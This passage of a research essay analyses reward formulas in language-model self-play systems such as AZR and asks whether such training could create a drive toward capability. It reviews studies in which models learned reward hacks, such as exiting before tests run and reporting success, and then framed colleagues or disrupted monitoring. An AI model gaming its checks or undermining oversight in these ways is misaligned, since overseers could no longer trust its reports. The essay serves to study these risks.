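Under AZR's rule, a hard problem solved once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and a medium one solved four times earns 0.5. Under the 50 per cent target that Chae and colleagues tried, the hard problem earns 0.25 and the medium one earns 1.

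How these rewards change the proposer depends on the other problems in the batch. If half the proposals resemble the hard problem and half the medium one, AZR's rewards average 0.6875, with a standard deviation of 0.1875. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the hard problems an advantage of +1 and the medium ones −1. With the 50 per cent target, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.375, so the hard problems get −1 and the medium ones +1. Both rules are meant to favour learnable problems, but on this batch AZR's rule trains the proposer to write more hard problems, while the 50 per cent target trains it to write more medium ones.

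Early in training, many proposals are invalid, so the proposer mainly learns to write programs that run, and the choice of rule matters less. If half the batch crashes and gets a reward of −1, and the rest is split equally between hard and medium problems, both kinds of problem get positive advantages under either rule. Hard problems get about 1.2 and medium ones about 0.8 with AZR's rule, compared with about 0.5 and 1.4 with the 50 per cent target.

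When the proposer in Wingard's small reproduction finally learned the format, its reward rose only from a negative number to zero, which means it had not yet found learnable problems.

### The hardest problem still solved

Zhao and colleagues write that AZR gives the highest rewards to tasks of "moderate difficulty, where the solver occasionally succeeds". Their formula fits "occasionally succeeds" better than "moderate difficulty", because among problems the solver gets right at least once, it gives the highest reward to the one with the fewest successes.

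However, the solver often fails all eight attempts at a hard problem, and the problem then gets no reward. The table shows the average reward, taking this chance into account. The papers don't report these averages, but they follow from the published formulas.

| Solver's chance of success on each attempt | AZR's rule | 50 per cent target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
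| 1 in 4 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 3 in 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

AZR's average reward is highest when the solver succeeds about one time in four, but only because the solver makes so few attempts. If the solver makes n attempts and each has probability s of success, the average reward is (1 − s) − (1 − s)ⁿ. This peaks at s = 26 per cent for eight attempts, 11 per cent for 32 and 4 per cent for 128. Using more attempts to measure the solve rate more accurately would therefore push the proposer towards much harder problems.

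For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained teachers with AZR's formula. They used 32 attempts at each problem, so the formula favoured problems that the student would solve about one time in nine. Those teachers had a harder target than AZR's own proposer, which may have contributed to their uneven results.

Kwan and colleagues make the target explicit in SCOPE. For a task with an average mark of m and a target of τ, the difficulty reward is:

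1 − |m − τ| / min(τ, 1 − τ), or 0 if that is negative

They set τ to one half, which gives the same shape as R-Zero's rule. With τ at one quarter, a task with an average mark of 0.25 would receive a reward of 1, and any task with an average of 0.5 or more would receive 0. A designer can use τ to choose the difficulty directly, and that difficulty doesn't shift with the number of attempts.

### Rewards for lucky guesses

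A solve rate doesn't show why the solver succeeded. In a hypothetical AZR deduction task, a program squares a number, adds 1, and takes the remainder after dividing by 1,000,003. It repeats this 10,000 times and returns the final number's remainder after division by 4. Python computes the answer almost instantly, and the program passes every validity check. AZR bans two modules for scrambling data, hashlib and bcrypt, but this program needs only ordinary arithmetic.

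The solver can write at most about 8,000 tokens, too few to work through 10,000 steps, so it has to guess. If it guesses 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, it has a one-in-four chance of being right. The proposer's average reward is then 0.65, almost exactly the highest average possible under AZR's rule.

The solver learns nothing useful from this puzzle. When it guesses correctly, the update makes its response more probable, including whatever reasoning it invented to justify the guess. The same guess may be wrong on the next puzzle of this kind. Over many such puzzles, the solver might learn to present guesses as reasoned answers.

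A normal problem also stops earning reward once the solver has mastered it. Since the solver can't get better at guessing, puzzles like this could keep earning 0.65 for as long as training lasted. In a long run, they would be a steadier source of reward than problems that teach something.

R-Zero has the same weakness. If its proposer writes a true-or-false question and the solver effectively guesses at random, the proposer receives an average reward of about 0.75 before the repetition penalty, and the question passes the filter 89 per cent of the time. The majority answer is right only half the time, so the solver may train on a wrong answer.

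Guessing is much less of a problem when an answer has many parts that must all be right. STP's prover has to write a complete proof, and a proof found by luck is still valid and worth learning from. In AZR's induction tasks, the solver's program has to give the right output for hidden inputs as well as visible ones.

SCOPE can reward useless tasks even when none of the answers are guesses. Its judge marks each answer against several criteria, so an answer can get partial credit. If eight answers each meet half the criteria, the average mark is one half and the proposer gets the full difficulty reward. But all eight marks are the same, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. Kwan and colleagues justify the target of one half by saying that the variance of the marks, m(1 − m) for an average mark m, is highest there. That formula is correct when answers are marked right or wrong, but with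 partial credit the variance can be zero at any average.

SOAR protects better against lucky-guess puzzles. A set of only such puzzles would probably not help the student with the real problems, so its average reward would be close to zero. But one such puzzle in a useful set would still receive that set's reward.

### Rewarded for its own improvement?

AZR's learnability reward is only a proxy for the model's expected improvement. The program computes the reward before the weights change, so any resulting improvement can't affect it. Readers of the AZR paper could reasonably conclude that the model is rewarded for improving itself, because the general scheme that Zhao and colleagues describe does reward expected improvement.

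The reward for a problem usually falls as the solver improves. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75. It falls to 0.25 at six successes and to zero at eight. The exception is a problem that the solver had always failed, for which the reward rises from 0 to 0.875 when the solver first succeeds in one of eight attempts. Under a 50 per cent target, the reward rises until the solver succeeds half the time and then falls.

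Kwan and colleagues describe a similar effect in SCOPE, where the solver has less to learn from current tasks as it gets better at them. They conclude that the proposer has to keep changing its tasks, and the reward does encourage this. But the proposer could get just as much reward with a solver that never improved, as long as it had a supply of problems that this solver got right a quarter of the time. When the solver improves, the proposer's job gets harder and its reward doesn't increase.

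### What the update leaves out

AZR uses the same network to propose and solve problems, so its weights determine both which problems it proposes and how often it solves them. A small change to the weights could therefore raise the proposer's average reward by making highly rewarded problems more common, or by changing the solve rate on the problems it already proposes.

The exact gradient of the average proposer reward is the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest. It includes both effects:

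gradient = average of (r × ∇log π) + average of ∇r

Here r is the reward for a problem, π is the probability that the network writes that problem, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. We call the part with π the writing term and the part with ∇r the solving term.

AZR's objective can reward the proposer both for the problems it writes and for changes in the solver, because Zhao and colleagues define the reward as a function of the problem and of the network itself. Their update rule includes only the first. It converts the reward to an advantage, treats that advantage as a fixed number, and uses it to make the proposer's text more or less probable, so the proposer gets no credit for any change in the solver. This comparison is an inference from the formulas printed in the paper, and the released code could differ.

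The solving term would have an odd effect if AZR included it. With eight attempts, the average reward changes with the solver's chance of success, s, at this rate:

8(1 − s)⁷ − 1

When s is one half, the rate is about −0.94. The solving term would therefore push the network to fail more often at a problem it solves half the time, because failing would make the problem count as harder.

The solver's own reward pushes the other way, towards success, at a rate of 1 if right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and the two roles have equal weight in the objective (λ = 1). The two pushes nearly cancel, leaving about 0.06, so the network would get only a sixteenth of the usual push to improve at the problem. If λ were 0.5, which the general scheme allows, the exact gradient would train the network to get worse at it. The solving term would help the network improve only on problems that the solver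 gets right less than about 26 per cent of the time.

The real system is more complicated, since wrong answers earn −0.5 and the program scales the rewards for each role separately. Still, the calculation shows that AZR probably works better because its update omits the solving term. It also shows that the stated objective is far from a reward for self-improvement, since following it exactly with AZR's formula would often favour a weaker solver.

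The update credits only the text the proposer wrote, and an experiment in the AZR paper shows why this matters. Some proposed programs contained global variables, values stored outside the main function, that could give away the answer. When Zhao and colleagues removed these variables before the solver saw the programs, performance on the self-play tasks dropped noticeably. They suggest that the proposer couldn't learn properly because its reward came from the edited program, while the update applied to the original.

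In R-Zero's standard version, the solving term is zero because the proposer and solver have separate weights. Changing the proposer's weights can affect its reward only by changing the problems it writes. The single-network version of R-Zero is missing the same term as AZR.

### One copy rewarded for another's gain

In SOAR, Sundaram and colleagues reward only the student's improvement. They do not include the teacher's own score on the hard problems in the reward.

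Separating the two models also removes one way to inflate the reward. A single model rewarded for how much its own score rose after practice could increase its reward by doing badly on the first test. SOAR's teacher doesn't take either test, so it can't directly lower the starting score.

Even this reward misses some kinds of progress. Sundaram and colleagues score the student on a single answer, produced by choosing the most probable token at every step. If training raises the student's chance of solving a problem from one in 400 to one in five but the single answer is still wrong, the teacher gets no reward for that improvement. Any improvement that changes the single answer from wrong to right counts in full, however small it is.

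None of the systems in the table rewards a model for its own measured improvement. The version of AZR with the cosine reward from *CompassPlay* comes closer, because that reward estimates how much practice on a problem would help the same network with a set of target problems. The program makes this estimate before the practice takes place, so a problem can earn a high reward and then fail to help. The update would still make the model more likely to propose similar problems.

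## Whether a general drive results

None of the reward formulas gives a model credit for its own measured improvement, but a formula doesn't determine what the network learns from it. A network that only follows the proposer prompt and a network with a general drive toward capability could write the same hard program and get the same reward. They would behave differently only in other situations. Most of the evidence on how trained habits carry over to new situations comes from experiments outside self-play.

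### Growth without a drive

Self-play models often improve from one round to the next, but this need not reflect ambition. The training script is enough to explain it, because it keeps repeating the loop whatever tendencies the network has picked up. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's board-game program, became stronger than any human at Go by playing against itself, without ever seeking out a better opponent.

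In the LessWrong discussion *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM*, one participant suggested that a system like AZR could bootstrap its way to superintelligence, and compared it with the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself. Another cited evidence that RLVR may not take a model beyond what its base model can do. Both arguments were about the training loop and did not depend on the model wanting anything.

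In practice the growth often slows quickly. Yu and colleagues report results for two Qwen mathematics models trained repeatedly on their own pseudo-labels. By the third round, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or made the models worse.

The self-play loop stops improving the model when the training run ends, while a drive toward capability could persist afterwards. But the loop has its own risks. The person who opened the LessWrong discussion noted that the usual ways of shaping a model's behaviour assume a fixed environment, while in AZR the task generator is part of the agent. Developers therefore can't list in advance what the model will practise, and it could acquire a dangerous skill without any drive to acquire it. If developers let a model start its own training runs, a model with a drive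 toward capability could use the loop to pursue it.

### A goal that fits the training

Reinforcement learning can produce an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, the agent's goal and the designer's goal lead to the same actions during training, and to different actions only when the situation changes.

Langosco and colleagues published the classic demonstration in 2022, using a video game called CoinRun. An agent ran and jumped past obstacles and earned a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still cleared the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Heading right had always earned the same reward as heading for the coin, so training did not favor either one. When the coin's position varied in even a small share of the training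 levels, the agent missed it much less often.

AZR's proposer would likewise produce the same puzzles and earn the same reward whether it learned to write hard puzzles when the prompt asks for them or to make everything harder. Unlike SOAR or the standard version of R-Zero, AZR would carry either habit into the released model, because its two roles share weights. The drop in refusals after self-play shows that such training can affect unrelated requests.

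However, the network spends half its training as the solver, where it gets no reward for making problems harder. A solver that answers a harder question than the one in its prompt will usually be wrong. The solver's prompts therefore work like the levels with a moved coin, and they should teach the network to make problems harder only when it is asked to propose them.

They help less against a drive toward capability. A network that sought to become a better problem-solver would write hard puzzles as proposer and try to give correct answers as solver, so neither role would expose it. But an ordinary network would do much the same in both roles. CoinRun shows that an unintended goal can survive training when it fits the reward, but we need another reason to think this particular goal would arise.

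### When narrow training spreads

Experiments on emergent misalignment provide the best evidence that training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour broadly. In the original 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code that users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned, or 65 per cent when the questions resembled programming tasks. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a larger version of the coder models that Zhao and colleagues used for AZR.

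Training on harmless data can also lead a model to give misaligned answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model to express odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it also began to give some misaligned answers. We therefore can't assume that training on puzzles is safe just because puzzles are harmless.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, is closer to self-play because it used reinforcement learning on automatically marked programming tasks. It examined reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. The researchers told a model about several cheats, either in its prompt or by fine-tuning it on invented documents, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program before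 the tests ran and reported success. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated tests. According to Dubiński and colleagues, later safety training on chat-style prompts reduced misalignment to zero in chat tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in 2026 with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them, every model still learned to use them in most runs. The wider misalignment was much less consistent. In the runs they list, the average misalignment score was between 2 and 15 per cent. These averages seem to count two discarded tests as zeros, and the four remaining tests alone give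 a range of about 3.5 to 22 per cent. Most of the total came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague. In the run with the highest average, the model did so 71 per cent of the time but tried to disrupt monitoring only 3 per cent of the time.

Golechha and colleagues also saw more misalignment when they left out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which AZR omits too. They compared only a few runs, though, and don't claim this is a general rule.

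MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that cheating led to other bad behaviour because pretraining had already linked the two. Setting hard puzzles, by contrast, is mostly associated with teachers, examiners and competitions. If the same mechanism operates in self-play, a proposer might be more likely to pick up a puzzle-setter's manner, perhaps including the bravado in the Llama trace, than a desire for power.

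Loopholes in the proposer's reward, such as puzzles that the solver can only guess at, seem a more likely source of trouble. The Anthropic results suggest that if the network treated exploiting them as cheating, it might become dishonest elsewhere too. That would be a serious failure, but it wouldn't necessarily give the network a drive to become more capable.

### Asking for the behaviour

The main reason to doubt that self-play creates a drive is that the proposer writes hard puzzles because its prompt asks for them. Research on inoculation prompting from late 2025 suggests that requesting a behavior in the training prompt can change how broadly that behavior generalizes.

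Tan and colleagues demonstrated the technique by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model learned both habits. They then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and left it out when they tested the model. It answered in English but still often used capitals. They think the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

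The same approach worked on emergent misalignment. Models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in their prompts still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers in ordinary tests. The instruction had to describe the behaviour, and one with similar wording that didn't mention faulty code failed to prevent the misalignment from spreading.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested the idea in four other settings. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model was fine-tuned entirely on programs that passed the one visible test by cheating. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model cheated less afterwards and wrote more correct programs than a model trained without the request. The result is relevant to AZR, which also starts from base models. But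 small changes in wording could matter a great deal. In a test of flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

Both groups used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. In the Anthropic study, inoculation reduced the spread of misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on one 7-billion-parameter model and got unclear results. On two tests, misalignment was highest under inoculation prompts.

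Self-play researchers didn't write their prompts as inoculations, but the same reasoning applies. If the prompt asks for difficulty, a difficult puzzle is weak evidence of a general preference for difficulty, and training puts little pressure on the model to develop one. Betley and colleagues made a similar comparison in the original insecure-code experiment. They trained a model on the same answers but had the users ask for insecure code for a class, and they found no broad misalignment.

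Dubiński and colleagues later showed that the behaviour could remain. GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom version gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned when the same questions were wrapped in a message about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o barely showed the effect. In other experiments, an instruction that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt could also trigger the behaviour.

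It can be hard to guess which prompts will bring out habits learned in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the best predictor, ahead of similarity in wording, was how closely the network's internal state resembled its state during training. A request for an exam paper might therefore bring out an AZR model's proposer habits even if it shares few words with the proposer prompt.

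Such hidden habits should be weaker in AZR because it learns from its own responses, and those responses include its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When later given the original training instruction, the model produced misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if it had been trained on false answers it wrote itself, and 21.6 per cent if another model had written them. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent, though part of that drop came from a change in format. The researchers suggest that reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" helps by attributing the behaviour to the user's request. AZR's proposals often begin similarly, by restating the prompt's request for a hard program.

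AZR will therefore most likely develop a habit tied to certain prompts, such as setting harder problems than a teacher wanted. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, however, the hidden behaviour spread, and the right cue brought out harmful answers on many subjects.

### What one reward can teach

Turner argues that reward instils habits of computation without itself becoming the goal, which gives a more general reason for doubt. On this view, an agent that has never tampered with its reward has never been reinforced for doing so.

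The base model can write a hard puzzle without any plan to improve itself, because the prompt asks for one and the model was trained on many puzzles and instructions. The reward would then reinforce those existing abilities. It would reinforce a drive toward capability only if that drive were already active in some responses and those responses scored better than the others.

Turner's argument, however, leaves open which other goals might form, so it doesn't rule out a drive. Golechha and colleagues suggest that variety matters. A network that faces only a few kinds of cheat can memorise each one, but with many kinds it may be simpler to learn to look for whatever earns reward. They haven't tested this. If they are right, AZR is among the safer systems, since its proposer sees only three kinds of task and nearly the same prompt each time. A system that wrote problems in hundreds of fields,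 each with a different marker, would be a greater concern.

AZR also rewards its proposer for each response separately. The proposer can't save anything for later, and it earns nothing for gathering resources or staying in operation. A stored puzzle becomes an example in later prompts, so one response can affect another, but the update gives the first response no credit for that. An agent that worked for days on a task might learn to secure computing power or protect its access because doing so helped it finish, but AZR's proposer has no opportunity to learn this.

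This argument will weaken as self-play moves to longer tasks. It also doesn't rebut the case for goal misgeneralization, because the CoinRun agent was never rewarded for reaching the end of the level itself. But that agent had practised running right thousands of times. A language model that has never gathered resources during self-play has had no such practice, so any tendency to gather them would have to come from pretraining or other training.

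The self-play runs were also short, at 15 steps for R-Zero's proposer and 500 for AZR. This offers limited reassurance, because a little fine-tuning can have large effects. Dubiński and colleagues describe a GPT-4.1 model trained on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life. When a question used the same unusual format as those 90 examples, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. However, that model was trained by supervised fine-tuning, which gives the network a target for every word, while AZR's reward is one number for a whole response. Wichers and colleagues saw early signs that inoculation protected less well after more training steps, so a longer run could weaken the protection that the proposer prompt provides.

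### Offering a model the choice

The most direct test would be to let a self-play model choose between easy and hard tasks when nobody has asked it to write a problem. No such test appears to have been published.

Anthropic has run a similar test on its own models. *Task Preferences*, an outside summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company compared models' choices between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 artificial tasks. Across all the models, the best predictors of a task's popularity were how helpful, harmless and difficult it seemed. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty. It was also the first model to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that require more independent work.

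A passage in the blogger thezvi's post *Fable and Mythos* says that a later model, Mythos 5, showed the strongest preference yet for "difficult, generative, and beneficial tasks". The blogger was glad, having worried when an earlier model, Opus 4.8, didn't show this preference. So some observers welcome a preference for difficulty as a sign of a healthy character, and the preference hasn't risen steadily from one model to the next. Anthropic's summary of the Mythos 5 system card also reports that the model liked creative and narrative tasks more than Opus 4.8 did. The model repeatedly asked researchers to check its statements about itself against evidence of its internal states.

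These results show that a language model can have a measurable preference for harder tasks, but not whether self-play causes one. These accounts don't mention the models training as proposers. The preference could come from pretraining text, from the character that Anthropic trains into its models, or from ordinary reinforcement learning on hard tasks. Choosing the harder of two tasks is also much narrower than a general drive.

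Anthropic's method would suit AZR well, because researchers could compare models that differ only in their training. They could offer pairs of tasks on the same subject, one easy and one hard, and present each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option cancels out. The comparison would need the base model, the full AZR model and the two controls missing from the safety tests: a version trained only as a solver and a model trained on human-written problems. With about 1,600 choices from each model, a rise from 50 to 55 per cent in the share of hard tasks chosen would usually be detectable. Base models often answer such questions badly, so it would be better to measure the probability each model gives to each option.

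The researchers should also repeat the test with prompts that mention an IQ test or a test subject, because Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that a habit could stay hidden without such cues.

A model could clearly prefer hard tasks without having a drive toward capability. To test for such a drive, researchers could offer the model a choice between a hard task that teaches nothing useful and an easy task that unlocks better tools for later work. A model that only preferred difficulty should choose the hard task. If the model kept choosing the easy task, even when told that no later work would follow, that would be much better evidence of a drive than anything self-play researchers have reported so far.
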